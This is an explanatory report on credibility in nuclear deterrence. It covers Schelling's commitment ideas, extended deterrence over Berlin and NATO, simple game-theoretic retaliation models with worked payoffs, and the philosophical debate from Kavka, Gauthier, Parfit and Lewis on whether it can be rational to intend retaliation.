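# Costly signals and credible threats in nuclear deterrence

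## Threats, games and private information: the background

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Every nuclear-armed state practises it in some form, and the United States also practises it on behalf of its allies. A state does not have to carry out its threat as long as the threat works. If an attack comes anyway, the state must either fight a war that may destroy it or back down. Its adversary can foresee that choice and may conclude that the threat is empty. Since the 1950s economists, political scientists and philosophers have argued over how a state can still make an adversary believe its threat. Many of their answers involve the state making it more damaging for itself to back down, or doing something that a bluffer would lose too much by copying.

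### Deterring, compelling and hurting

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book, the American economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which uses a threat to stop someone from acting, from what he called compellence, which uses a threat to make someone act. He illustrated the difference with two cars. A driver who parks across the road deters just by sitting there, because the other driver would have to cause any collision. A driver who wants to make the parked car move has a harder task, because he must drive at it so fast that he can no longer stop and only the other driver can prevent the crash. Compellence also needs a deadline, since otherwise the other side can put off complying indefinitely. It needs a stopping point too, because "go back" doesn't specify how far, whereas "stay where you are" is clear.

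Both kinds of threat must come with an assurance that the target will be spared if he complies. "One more step and I shoot" will not stop a man who expects to be shot whether or not he takes the step. Most of the theory concerns deterrence, and it usually involves a challenger, who may attack or seize something, and a defender, who threatens to respond.

Deterrence by denial means making an attack likely to fail, for instance by putting enough troops and tanks at the border. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to hurt the attacker so badly that even a successful attack would not be worth it. The political scientist Glenn Snyder worked out this distinction during the Cold War, and Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* uses it to analyse the Western alliance. Punishment is much harder to make credible. A defender under attack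 has an obvious reason to fight for his territory, but Schelling pointed out in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that inflicting pain gains and saves nothing directly. Apart from revenge, its only use is to change what the attacker does, and by the time the defender would carry out the punishment, the attack has already happened.

Nuclear weapons pushed the superpowers towards deterrence by punishment. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell, 2003) describes how strategists in the 1950s and early 1960s foresaw that the United States and the Soviet Union would each be able to absorb a massive nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker. This ability is called a second-strike capability, and the standard example is missiles on submarines that the enemy cannot find. When both sides have it, the result is called mutual assured destruction. Neither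 side can protect its cities, so each has to dissuade the other from attacking them.

Under mutual assured destruction, nobody doubts that the means of retaliation would survive, but the will to use them remains uncertain. In a speech that Time magazine excerpted, John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, said of retaliatory power and the will to use it that "one without the other is useless".

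Credibility is the challenger's estimate of how likely the defender is to carry out the threat. Suppose a challenger would gain 10 by seizing a territory if nobody responded, and would lose 990 if the defender responded with nuclear weapons. If the chance of a response is 1 per cent, the average gain is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 and the average loss is 0.01 × 990 = 9.9, so the challenger just breaks even. Any higher chance should deter the challenger. Because the potential loss is so large, a nuclear threat can deter with very little credibility, but it needs some, and a challenger who thinks the defender would have to be mad to respond may put the chance at zero.

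Resolve is how much a side would bear before giving way. Powell measures it as the largest risk of suffering a nuclear strike that a state will accept to prevail. A state has more resolve if it cares more about the issue or would lose more by yielding, and less if the possible catastrophe is worse. Credibility is the challenger's opinion of the defender's resolve, which can be too high or too low.

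### Berlin and other people's cities

Schelling observed that nobody seemed to doubt that American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether American missiles would strike Russia if Russia attacked France. Extended deterrence is the threat to retaliate for an attack on an ally, and Schelling treated the national border as a rough dividing line between threats that people readily believe and threats that take work to make credible. Joshua Pollack agrees in Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017). In his view, it is not hard to make a credible promise to answer a nuclear strike on the homeland with nuclear weapons, because vengeance is a powerful motive, but it is hard to make a credible promise to use them against a limited conventional attack somewhere peripheral. This is a reasonable reading of how people behave, but it does not show that a leader would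 gain anything by taking revenge. The nuclear retaliation game addresses that harder question.

Washington made the hard promise central to its policy in the 1950s, partly to save money. Dulles (1954) complained in *The Evolution of Foreign Policy*, a speech in New York, that security was costing over $50 billion a year and that preparing to meet every local attack with local forces meant being ready to fight everywhere from the Arctic to the tropics. The Eisenhower administration wanted "a maximum deterrent at a bearable cost", so it had decided to rely mainly on a great capacity to retaliate instantly, by means and at places of its own choosing. The policy became known as "massive retaliation", although Dulles's phrase was "massive retaliatory power". Time's *Emphasis on Capacity* reports that he soon qualified the policy, telling journalists he had never said the United States would retaliate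 instantly, only that it must be able to.

The policy looked weakest in West Berlin. American, British and French troops held the western half of the city, deep inside communist East Germany, but had no hope of defending it against the Soviet army. A nuclear threat therefore had to protect it, and as the Soviet arsenal grew, carrying out that threat came to look like national suicide. Pollack thinks it is only a modest exaggeration to say that the classic American writing on deterrence, from the late 1950s and early 1960s, was entirely about West Berlin.

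The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961) records a meeting in Paris that year between the French president, Charles de Gaulle, and John F. Kennedy. De Gaulle said that each superpower could now destroy the other, and that the United States would therefore find it extremely difficult to decide to use nuclear weapons. He expected it to do so only if it felt its own territory was directly threatened. Kennedy replied that the defence of Europe and the defence of the United States were the same thing. He then asked how France, if it built its own bomb, would convince the Germans that it would use it for them. De Gaulle answered that the Rhine is much narrower than the Atlantic.

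People usually express the worry as a question about whether the United States would trade an American city for a European one. Ford (2026), in *A New Force Posture Concept for Europeanizing Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, calls the question impolite but useful. Rühle (2026), in *U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks it is the wrong question. Rühle, who spent over thirty years on NATO's staff, says that a president asked in those terms would always answer no, and should. Washington has told the thirty-odd countries under its protection only that it will not rule out a nuclear response. That is a fair description of the policy, but a challenger still has to estimate the chance that the United States would act, and the sums above suggest that a small chance might be enough to deter. Whether that chance stays above zero is uncertain. Fix and Fiott (2026), in *Europe’s Defense Dilemma*, warn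 that American disengagement from Europe could undermine the credibility of the nuclear guarantee. Kennedy's question to de Gaulle is also relevant again. In March 2026 President Macron offered European allies closer involvement in French deterrence, but as Rühle notes, the decision to fire would still rest with the French president alone.

### How to read a game

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. An example about a family car can introduce the parts relevant to this report.

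A father is driving his daughter to the beach, and she is kicking the back of his seat. He says he will turn round and go home if she does it again. She chooses whether to kick again, and if she does, he chooses whether to go home or drive on. A game tree is a diagram of these choices, with a point for each decision and a branch for each option. At the end of every path is a number for each player, called the payoff, which is higher for outcomes the player likes better. Payoffs cover everything a player cares about, including pride and spite.

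| Path through the tree | Daughter's payoff | Father's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| She stops kicking | 2 | 3 |
| She kicks, he drives on | 3 | 1 |
| She kicks, he goes home | 0 | 0 |

The daughter enjoys kicking but would hate to miss the beach. The father wants peace, but he wants the beach as well.

A strategy is a complete plan, covering what a player would do at every point where he might have to choose, including points the game never reaches. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only his own. This game has two, leaving aside plans that involve tossing a coin. In the first, the daughter kicks and the father's plan is to drive on. In the second, she stops, and his plan is to go home if she kicks. In the second equilibrium, she has no reason to change because kicking would bring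 her 0 instead of 2. He has no reason to change either, because she never kicks and so he never has to go home.

The equilibrium in which the daughter stops is suspect because it rests on a threat that her father would not want to carry out. We can see this by backward induction, which starts at the last decision and works towards the first. If she has just kicked, driving on gives the father 1 and going home gives him 0, so he drives on. The daughter can work that out, so she kicks, which gives her 3, rather than stopping, which gives her 2.

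The economist Reinhard Selten turned this reasoning into a general test in the 1960s. A subgame is the part of a game that runs from some decision onwards, considered as a game of its own. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies in which every player's choice is best in every subgame, whether or not play reaches it. Only kicking and driving on passes this test, which gives an exact meaning to the everyday phrase "empty threat".

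The result depends on the payoffs, though. Some fathers can't stand having their seat kicked and would rather go home. If such a father's payoff for going home after a kick is 2, and his other payoffs stay the same, backward induction has him turning the car round. His daughter foresees this and stops kicking. His threat works without any trick, as long as she knows his preferences.

### What the other side cannot see

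Usually she would not know for certain whether the father would drive on or go home. Private information is anything one player knows and another does not, and types are possible versions of a player that differ in their private information. Here the father's type is lenient if he would drive on and strict if he would go home. He knows his own type, but she can only assign a probability to each.

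Suppose she puts the chance that he is strict at one in five. Kicking then gives her 3 four times out of five and 0 otherwise, an average of 2.4, so she kicks rather than stop and get 2. She would stop only if she thought the chance was at least one in three. If he is in fact strict, his sincere threat fails because she thought he was probably bluffing. They go home, and he gets 2 and she gets 0, whereas if she had stopped, he would have gotten 3 and she would have gotten 2.

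The father could say that he means it, but a lenient father can say so too. Imagine a hundred such families, with twenty strict fathers and eighty lenient ones. If all hundred fathers say "I mean it", the daughter learns nothing, and she should still put the chance that her father is strict at a fifth. If all the strict fathers but only twenty of the lenient ones say it, half of the forty who speak are strict. A daughter who hears the words should then raise her estimate from a fifth to a half, which is enough to make her stop. This way of revising a probability in the light of evidence is Bayes's rule. The strength of the evidence depends on how much less often lenient fathers produce it than strict ones. But if the words made daughters stop, every lenient father would have a reason to use them, all eighty would do so, and the estimate would drop back to a fifth.

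Theorists call a statement cheap talk if it carries no direct penalty and binds nobody. Cheap talk works well between people who want the same thing, such as two drivers agreeing which side of the road to use. In a confrontation, a rival learns little from it, because a bluffer wants to be believed as much as an honest speaker does. Theorists use the signalling model, which a later section sets out, to identify acts that the lenient type would not find worth copying.

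Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, put this problem at the centre of the study of war. War is costly for both sides, so there ought to be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting, and Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to reach it. He argued that leaders know things about their strength and willingness to fight that other states do not, and that they have an incentive to misrepresent them to get a better deal. Talking may therefore not reveal who is resolved, at least not without creating a real risk of war. Fearon objected to the usual explanation, that leaders miscalculate, because it left out why they don't simply talk and clear the matter up.

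### Unwilling, or unable to prove it

The two fathers in the car example have different problems. The lenient father has a commitment problem, because when the moment comes he will not want to do what he threatened. Explaining himself better will not help, since the better his daughter understands him, the less she has to fear. He has to change what he would do, either by removing the option of driving on or by making that option worse for him. The strict father has an information problem, because he already has reason to carry out his threat but has no way of showing it.

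Schelling described both problems in one remark about telling the Russians that America would fight for its allies. "Saying so, unfortunately, does not make it true," he wrote, and even when it is true, people may not believe it. Fearon also uses the term "commitment problem", but for cases where states cannot agree on a settlement because one of them would later have a reason to break it. The underlying problem is similar, since no court can hold a state to its bargains or its threats.

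The two problems tend to occur together in real disputes, and de Gaulle raised both in a single conversation with Kennedy. He described a commitment problem when he argued that a country open to destruction would find it extremely hard to use its weapons for someone else. When Kennedy assured him that America regarded European territory as its own, he answered, "Since you say so, Mr. President, I believe you," but then raised the information problem by asking whether anyone could be certain. He also wondered at what point the United States would actually fire, and said that in Kennedy's place he would not know either.

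That last comment is awkward for the theory, which generally assumes that a player knows his own type. Schelling had a similar doubt. He called an American commitment less a policy than a prediction, and thought that nobody in May 1950 could have said with confidence whether the United States would fight for South Korea, as it did the next month.

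## Why a leader has no reason to retaliate after a first strike

The simplest version of the commitment problem sets aside Schelling's doubt and assumes that both the defender and the challenger know exactly what the defender would want after a nuclear attack. The challenger would gain by attacking if the defender did not retaliate. By the time the defender has to choose, his cities are gone and nothing he does will bring them back. Retaliating would gain him nothing and would risk another attack with whatever missiles the challenger has left. Because the defender will do what is best for him at that moment, he will not retaliate. The challenger can foresee this, so he attacks.

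The philosopher David Lewis (1986), in *Buy like a MADman, use like a NUT*, pointed out that an attacker can discourage retaliation by threatening further punishment if the defender retaliates. The defender can threaten to respond to that punishment too, but the attacker may doubt this threat for the same reason he doubted the original threat to retaliate.

### The retaliation game

The challenger first chooses whether to attack. If he does, the defender chooses whether to retaliate. The payoffs here are invented, but their order matches the argument's assumptions.

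| Outcome | Challenger's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, no retaliation | 10 | −100 |
| Attack, retaliation | −100 | −105 |

Like the game in the family car, this game has two Nash equilibria if we leave aside plans that involve chance. In the peaceful equilibrium, the defender plans to retaliate and the challenger does not attack. Attacking would give the challenger −100 instead of 0, and the defender's plan does not lower his payoff because he never has to carry it out. In the other equilibrium, the defender plans not to retaliate and the challenger attacks. The challenger gets 10 and the defender gets −100, which retaliating would reduce to −105.

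Only the equilibrium in which the challenger attacks is subgame perfect. After a first strike, the defender gets −100 if he holds his fire and −105 if he retaliates, so he does not retaliate. A challenger who foresees this will attack, because attacking yields 10 and not attacking yields 0. The result depends on the five-point difference between the defender's payoffs, which represents what he still has left to lose after the strike.

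The defender is therefore 100 points worse off because he is free to choose. If he had no choice but to retaliate, the challenger would leave him alone. Most of Schelling's remedies start from that observation. Philosophers have also asked whether a leader could rationally intend to retaliate, knowing that he would have no reason to follow through.

### When the victim is an ally

Now suppose the challenger attacks the defender's ally. If the defender does nothing, he loses only the ally, and his payoff is −20. If he retaliates, the challenger destroys his cities as well, and his payoff falls to −120. Backward induction still predicts that he won't retaliate, because it depends only on which payoff is higher. But retaliating would lower his payoff by 100 points, compared with 5 for a defender who has already lost his cities, so he would need a much stronger motive to do it.

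Extended deterrence, the threat to retaliate for an attack on an ally, is therefore harder to make credible. The leader's own cities are still standing, and the benefit of retaliating would have to be enormous to justify losing them. This is so even though retaliation might halt an army invading the ally, whereas it might achieve nothing once the leader's own cities have been destroyed.

The comparison also assumes that an attack on the homeland destroys nearly all of it. If the challenger hits one air base, or even one city, the defender still has most of his country to lose, so his position is much closer to that of a defender whose ally has been attacked. He might hesitate to retaliate, even if he would certainly avenge the destruction of his whole country.

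American opinion follows the same pattern. Sullivan's *Americans Hesitant to Use Nuclear Weapons to Defend Allies* reports a March 2022 Chicago Council on Global Affairs poll in which 72 per cent of respondents would support nuclear retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. Only 44 per cent would support it for a nuclear attack on a NATO ally, even though the question reminded them that their country had promised to defend its allies with nuclear weapons. A president need not follow the polls, but a challenger might well use them to predict what a president would do.

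### Would retaliation really bring nothing?

The weakest premise is probably that the defender gains nothing by striking back. An attacker will usually have some missiles left, and destroying them could save lives. Strategists call attacks on the enemy's forces counterforce, and they call the aim of saving lives this way damage limitation. Lewis argued that even after tens of millions of deaths it would be worth saving tens of millions more, and that a modest strike on the remaining missiles would be better than waiting to see what the enemy did with them. If such a strike spared the defender 10 points of damage, retaliating would give him −95, which is better than the −100 he gets by not retaliating, so his threat would be credible.

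Lewis nevertheless thought counterforce was a dangerous way to make threats believable. To convince an enemy that counterforce would be worth the risk, a country needs a very effective force, and such a force works best before the enemy has damaged it. This gives the country a reason to strike first and the enemy a reason to fire its missiles before losing them. It also encourages an arms race, because the force has to keep pace with whatever the enemy builds. Lewis wanted a small counterforce capability for the lives it might save, and was content to make no special effort to strengthen deterrence.

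*US Nuclear Deterrence Policy and Its Problems*, from the Berlin research institute SWP, describes an American debate about a "counterforce revolution", in which precise conventional weapons, cyberwarfare and better methods of hunting submarines make it easier to neutralise an enemy's arsenal. If that is right, limiting damage is a better reason to retaliate than it was in 1986, but the temptation to strike first has also grown.

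A leader who badly wants revenge on the people who destroyed his country does have a reason to retaliate. For retaliation to be worthwhile, revenge need only be worth more than 5 points to him in the homeland game, but it must be worth more than 100 in the ally game.

McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017), in *'Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It'*, think the desire for revenge is what makes a second strike believable at all. They argue that revenge evolved because people who were known to hit back suffered fewer attacks. But the avenger isn't thinking about future attacks. He expects striking back to feel good, and this expectation overrides his usual weighing of gains and losses. That makes him frightening, because he can't be dissuaded by the argument that revenge is useless. They add that this deters attacks on allies less well, because allies' deaths may not arouse the same fury.

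Revenge is a common motive, but McDermott and her co-authors overstate when they call it universal and automatic. When YouGov asked Americans in March 2024 about a nuclear response to a nuclear attack on their country, 62 per cent were in favour and 19 per cent against. A month earlier, YouGov had offered respondents several possible reactions to a nuclear attack on an American city. Only 38 per cent chose nuclear retaliation, and 27 per cent preferred to declare war without using nuclear weapons. For a nuclear attack on a Ukrainian city, 13 per cent chose nuclear retaliation. The questions differ too much to show a change in opinion, but the results suggest that many people who would approve of a nuclear response would choose something else if they could.

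People also differ in how much they want to punish. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, found that psychological biases increased support for nuclear strikes particularly among those with strongly punitive attitudes. The respondents had not just lost a city and did not command missiles, so the results are only a rough guide to how a real leader would act. But they make it reasonable to treat vengefulness as part of a leader's type, which a challenger has to guess.

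A leader might also retaliate out of duty, because he feels that he owes it to the dead or must keep his word. But he could just as easily feel a duty not to retaliate. Lewis described destroying the enemy's cities after deterrence had failed as "a vast massacre, serving no good purpose whatever". Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence*, accepted that some nuclear weapons have legitimate uses, such as intercepting ballistic missiles or sinking submarines, but these are very different from burning cities. A leader with these scruples would lose far more than 5 points by retaliating against cities.

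### One chance in eleven

The argument also treats the challenger as certain that the defender will hold his fire. Suppose instead that he puts the chance of retaliation at *p*. Attacking then brings him 10 with probability 1 − *p* and −100 with probability *p*, so on average he gets

10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*.

This falls below 0, his payoff for staying at home, when *p* is more than 1/11, or about 9 per cent. In general, if staying at home is worth 0, the threshold is the gain from an unanswered attack divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from retaliation.

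A low threshold is not enough to deter an attack. If the challenger knows the defender's payoffs and knows that the defender is rational, the chance of retaliation is zero, below the threshold of 1/11. Private information is one possible source of a higher chance. If nine in ten leaders would hold their fire and one wants revenge badly enough to retaliate, a challenger who cannot tell them apart faces a one in ten chance of retaliation. On average, attacking gives him 9 − 10 = −1, so he does not attack, even when the leader he faces is one of the nine who would not retaliate.

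Lewis described the policy of assured destruction as another way of using this arithmetic. If retaliation is unlikely, a state can threaten to make it so terrible that even a small chance of it deters. Raising the challenger's loss from 100 to 1,000 lowers the threshold, the probability of retaliation needed to deter, from 9 per cent to 1 per cent. But a leader may be less willing to order a larger massacre, and if his willingness falls as fast as the threshold, the bigger threat deters no better than the smaller one.

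The threshold also depends on how bad peace looks to the challenger. If he expects his regime to collapse or his enemy to strike first, not attacking might be worth −50 to him. He would then attack unless the chance of retaliation was more than 6/11, or about 55 per cent. A one in ten chance of retaliation, which was enough to deter a challenger who was comfortable with peace, would be far too low to deter him.

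### Existential deterrence

McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, thought strategists overcomplicated deterrence. In "The Bishops and the Bomb", a 1983 essay for The New York Review of Books, he defended what he called existential deterrence, the view that a country's nuclear weapons deter its enemies simply by existing, as long as the country can still respond with them after an attack. If Bundy was right, much of what governments do to prove their resolve is unnecessary.

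Lewis explained the idea with a burglar who is thinking of robbing a man who keeps a tiger. A sensible burglar stays away because he knows tigers are dangerous, without trying to predict what this one would do and how he would respond. He wouldn't trust an argument that this particular tiger was harmless. Similarly, a government may understand why its enemy would have no reason to retaliate and still be unwilling to risk its cities on that reasoning.

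This is a plausible account of how cautious leaders think, and it explains how a threat can deter even when nobody can say why the defender would carry it out. But Lewis acknowledged that it requires an enemy who is averse to risk, pessimistic, sceptical and conservative. An enemy willing to gamble might attack anyway. The analogy also works better for attacks on the defender itself than for attacks on its allies. It is less clear that a tiger would deter a burglar from robbing the house next door, which is roughly the kind of protection the United States claims to give its allies.

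Powell asks why two nuclear arsenals that can each survive an attack don't cancel each other out. Existential deterrence gives both governments a reason to be careful, but it doesn't determine which of them should give way when they want the same city.

Dupuy (2021), in *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, goes further than Lewis and argues that only existential deterrence can preserve even some of the rationality of nuclear deterrence. His defence relies on a metaphysics of time in which the actual and the potential coincide and future events happen necessarily. He concludes that nuclear deterrence looks like an ethical abomination within that framework. Lewis's burglar only has to distrust his own predictions, so Dupuy seems to assume more than he needs to reach a similar conclusion.

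### Perfect deterrence theory

The political scientist Frank Zagare and the mathematician Marc Kilgour object to how Schelling and other classical theorists handle the problem. *Credibility and deterrence*, a chapter of their 2000 book, begins with a remark by Richard Nixon: "A rational deterrent cannot be based on irrational responses." They argue that classical theory breaks this rule by supposing that states can commit themselves to irrational acts.

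In *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, Zagare uses the game of Chicken to argue that classical deterrence theory contradicts itself. Two drivers race towards each other. Each would most like to drive on while the other swerves, then for both to swerve, then to swerve alone, and would least like to crash. Classical theorists often used this game to represent the nuclear stand-off. But if both drivers are going to swerve, either could do better by driving on, so mutual restraint is not a Nash equilibrium. Zagare says that classical theorists can explain the long peace between the superpowers only by treating each government as rational when it holds back and irrational when it threatens mutual destruction. Zagare (2023) adds that contradictory assumptions allow a theorist to reach almost any conclusion, and that classical theorists have in fact disagreed about whether more countries should have nuclear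 weapons.

Zagare and Kilgour's alternative, perfect deterrence theory, requires players to choose rationally at every point in the game. In this theory, a threat is credible only if the defender would prefer to carry it out. Credibility in this sense depends on the defender's preferences rather than on the challenger's estimate of whether the defender would carry out the threat, although a rational challenger would base that estimate on those preferences. A threat is capable if carrying it out would leave the challenger worse off than if he had never acted.

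In one of Zagare's games, a challenger can demand something, and the defender can then concede or resist. If the defender resists, the challenger can back down or go to war. The table ranks the outcomes for the defender and two different challengers, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Outcome | Cautious challenger | Warlike challenger | Defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demand | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Demand, defender concedes | 4 | 4 | 2 |
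| Demand, resistance, challenger backs down | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Demand, resistance, war | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The defender always prefers conceding to war, so his threat to fight is never credible in Zagare's sense. Yet he still deters a cautious challenger, who would back down if resisted. The defender can therefore resist safely, and the challenger does better by making no demand. A warlike challenger would rather fight than back down, so the defender concedes and the challenger makes the demand. Deterrence fails in this case because the challenger's threat is credible, even though the defender's preferences are the same.

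This usefully corrects the habit of looking only at the defender, but it applies better to a dispute like Berlin than to an all-out first strike. The cautious challenger avoids starting a dispute because he would have to back down later, which is impossible in a first strike once the missiles have landed.

Powell defends the classical approach by arguing that although a state cannot credibly threaten to start a suicidal war on purpose, it can credibly take steps that might cause one by accident. Zagare and Kilgour answer that this argument remains consistent with rational choice only by assuming that irrational acts are sometimes carried out anyway. Their answer is somewhat persuasive if the risk comes from a leader losing self-control, but much less so if it comes from a mistaken radar warning or an officer who has lost contact with his superiors.

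Private information can also answer the charge of inconsistency. The nine leaders who would not retaliate can all be rational, and so can the challenger who leaves them alone because he might be facing the tenth. Perfect deterrence theory allows for players who don't know each other's preferences, so the charge is strongest against theories in which everyone knows that retaliation would be irrational but expects it anyway. Another answer is to drop the assumption of strict self-interest for both sides, as McDermott and her co-authors do. The political scientist Christopher Achen, whom Zagare quotes, observed that rational deterrence theory already assumes that nations are not always rationally self-interested. Zagare treats this assumption as an embarrassment for the theory, but it may be accurate.

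Zagare and Kilgour are right that nobody should assume rationality only when it is convenient. But their theory takes as given whether the defender prefers fighting or conceding. A government whose payoff is −100 for conceding and −105 for retaliating can learn from the theory that its threat isn't credible, but it still has to find a way to make retaliating the better choice.

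## Whether it can be rational to intend what would be irrational to do

The simplest remedy would be for the defender to decide, before any attack, that he will retaliate. If the challenger knew of this decision, he would not attack, and the defender would never lose the five points that retaliating would take from him. In the 1970s and 1980s, several philosophers asked whether a rational or decent person can make such a decision, knowing that he will have no reason to carry it out.

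### Kavka's three paradoxes

Gregory Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, because leaks or spies would probably expose a bluff. The nation also knows that retaliating would be wrong. It would kill millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to wipe out humanity. Kavka called this a special deterrent situation and gave it four conditions:

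- The defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people if he is to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust attack.
- Having that intention would very likely prevent the attack.
- The attack and the retaliation would both do enormous harm, and the retaliation would do roughly as much as the attack, or less.
- If the attack came anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

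Kavka added the moral assumption that when a vast amount of harm and serious injustice are at stake, people should do whatever has the best expected consequences, as long as this carries at most a small risk of their doing something absolutely forbidden, such as deliberately killing the innocent. He thought even most philosophers who believe in absolute prohibitions could accept this.

Kavka's first paradox is that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. This contradicts the principle that intending to do wrong is itself wrong. Kavka traced that principle through Aquinas, Kant and Bentham, and Anthony Kenny had used it to condemn nuclear deterrence altogether. Kavka found the principle plausible, since a man who means to kill his neighbour at the next insult is nearly as bad if the insult never comes. But intentions usually matter because of the acts they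 lead to, whereas a deterrent intention, if it works, prevents the occasion for carrying it out from arising. It does this through what Kavka called autonomous effects, meaning effects on other people that don't depend on anyone carrying out the intention.

The second paradox is that a rational and good person cannot form this intention to retaliate, even though forming it would be right and a vengeful person could form it easily. A good person treats the moral reasons against retaliating as decisive, and a rational person who treats them as decisive is not disposed to retaliate.

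According to the third paradox, a good person in this position ought to try to corrupt himself. He might put himself through some kind of re-education, hoping to come to prefer retribution to the lives of innocent people. Kavka compared him to a lazy student who enrols at a fine college to pick up his classmates' habits. By the same reasoning, a nation that is already vengeful might do wrong by reforming.

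The obvious alternative is to bluff, and Kavka conceded that bluffing would usually be promising, so few real situations would meet his definition. He replied that a defender could also try to corrupt himself while bluffing, which would make deterrence slightly more likely to work. But a corrupted leader is also more likely to destroy cities if deterrence fails, and the extra deterrence has to be worth that risk.

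### The toxin puzzle

Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) raises the question without war or morality. An eccentric billionaire shows a man a vial of toxin that would make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay him a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, he intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that never errs will check whether he does. The money will reach his account by ten in the morning, hours before he is due to drink the toxin, and he is free to change his mind once he has it.

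The million is harder to get than it looks. By the afternoon, the man will either have it or not, and drinking can only make him ill. He can foresee this at midnight, so he expects not to drink and therefore doesn't intend to. He can't plan to intend it now and change his mind later, because that is just a plan not to drink. He could give himself a reason to drink by promising someone that he will, signing away his fortune if he doesn't, or hiring a hitman to kill him if he leaves the vial full. But the contract forbids all such arrangements, as well as hypnosis.

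Kavka concluded that intentions are only partly voluntary. Evidence constrains what people can believe, even when a different belief would benefit them, and reasons for acting constrain what they can intend in much the same way. In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a man offered a million dollars to intend to drink a toxin has a reason to form the intention but no reason to drink. A leader who wants to intend retaliation is in the same position, and can't form the intention just by repeating "I will do it."

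Much of the force of Kavka's example depends on the scanner being perfect, though. Wapner (2024) puts the accuracy of real lie detection at roughly 70 to 80 per cent. At 75 per cent, a man who falsely says that he intends to drink collects the million one time in four, so he averages $250,000 and avoids the illness. A sincere man averages $750,000 but is ill for a day. The advantage of sincerity shrinks as the detector gets less accurate, and disappears at 50 per cent. Governments rely on spies and guesswork to detect each other's intentions, so a leader who can't form the intention may lose less than Kavka's example suggests.

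### Gauthier's argument

In "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" (1984), David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to adopt the intention to retaliate, it is also rational to retaliate when deterrence fails.

He began by asking when the intention is worth having. Let *a* be the chance of an attack if the defender does not intend to retaliate, and *b* the chance if he does. Let *L* be his loss from an attack he leaves unanswered, and *R* his larger loss from one he answers. If peace is worth 0, the intention pays when *bR* is less than *aL*, which is the same as

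(*a* − *b*)/*a* > (*R* − *L*)/*R*.

The left side is the proportion by which the intention reduces the chance of attack. The right side is the extra harm from retaliating, as a share of everything the defender loses if he retaliates. In the retaliation game, *L* is 100 and *R* is 105, so the intention need only reduce the chance of attack by about 5 per cent. If the chance was 21 per cent without the intention, it has to fall below 20 per cent. When the victim is an ally, *L* is 20 and *R* is 120, so the chance has to fall by more than five-sixths, from 21 per cent to below 3.5 per cent.

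The sum leaves out the risk of accidental war and the effect of constant threats on both governments. In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin (1985) wanted any such calculation to include these, but also doubted that anyone had real figures for it. A State Department official had told him that in years of hearing about calculated risk he had "never seen a calculation".

*Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) reconstructs the rest of the argument. A rational agent does what best serves his aims, so forming the intention is rational if it passes the test above. But nobody can rationally intend an act he believes would be irrational, so retaliating must be rational too, even though it leaves the defender worse off than not retaliating. For Gauthier, a rational agent chooses the disposition that serves him best and then acts on it, without asking at every step whether another act would serve him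 better.

Kavka and Gauthier agree that a rational person can't intend to do what he thinks irrational. Kavka argues that retaliating would be irrational, so a rational person can't intend it. Gauthier reasons in the other direction, inferring that retaliating must be rational because intending it is. MacIntosh points out that Gauthier's reasoning sounds like a bad argument, since it seems to infer that something is true from the fact that it would be useful if it were. He allows that this might be acceptable if "rational" means whatever serves the agent's aims.

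### Choosing again after the attack

The most damaging objection came from the philosopher Mark Vorobej, whose argument MacIntosh develops. Gauthier holds that rational people act on the disposition that serves them best. Before an attack, that is the disposition to retaliate, but once the missiles have landed it is the disposition to hold fire, so by Gauthier's standard the defender should then switch. A defender who can foresee this can't form the intention to retaliate.

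Gauthier answers that the defender already took the possibility of failure into account when he adopted the intention, so reconsidering it now would count the same loss twice. MacIntosh replies that the situation has changed. Before the attack, the intention offered a good chance of peace along with some risk of having to retaliate, but after the attack there is no peace left to gain. This seems right. The defender may have been wise to accept the gamble, but that gives him no reason to lose another five points by retaliating once deterrence fails.

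Derek Parfit had attacked the same step in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with the case of a man whose family is at the mercy of an armed robber. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so that threats no longer move him and the robber gives up. Parfit argued that taking the drug is rational, but that what the man does under its influence is still irrational. Gauthier was not persuaded, and Parfit argued the point again in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001). Levy also denies, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, that a good reason for intending to drink the toxin becomes a reason for drinking it.

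MacIntosh nevertheless thinks that retaliation can be rational, for a different reason. He argues that a defender who would do better with different desires should adopt them. Once the defender really prefers to retaliate, both the intention and the act are rational in the ordinary sense. But this assumes that people can choose their desires more easily than their intentions, and the man offered the toxin would presumably have made himself want to drink it if he could.

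### Lewis's answer

In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), Lewis agreed with Kavka on the principle. Forming an intention and carrying it out are separate acts at different times, so one can be right and the other wrong. He took the same view of people. If missile crews really intend a useless massacre because their country needs them to, they are both "great patriots" and "fiends in human shape". Lewis, an atheist, saw no need for an overall verdict and was content to leave that to God.

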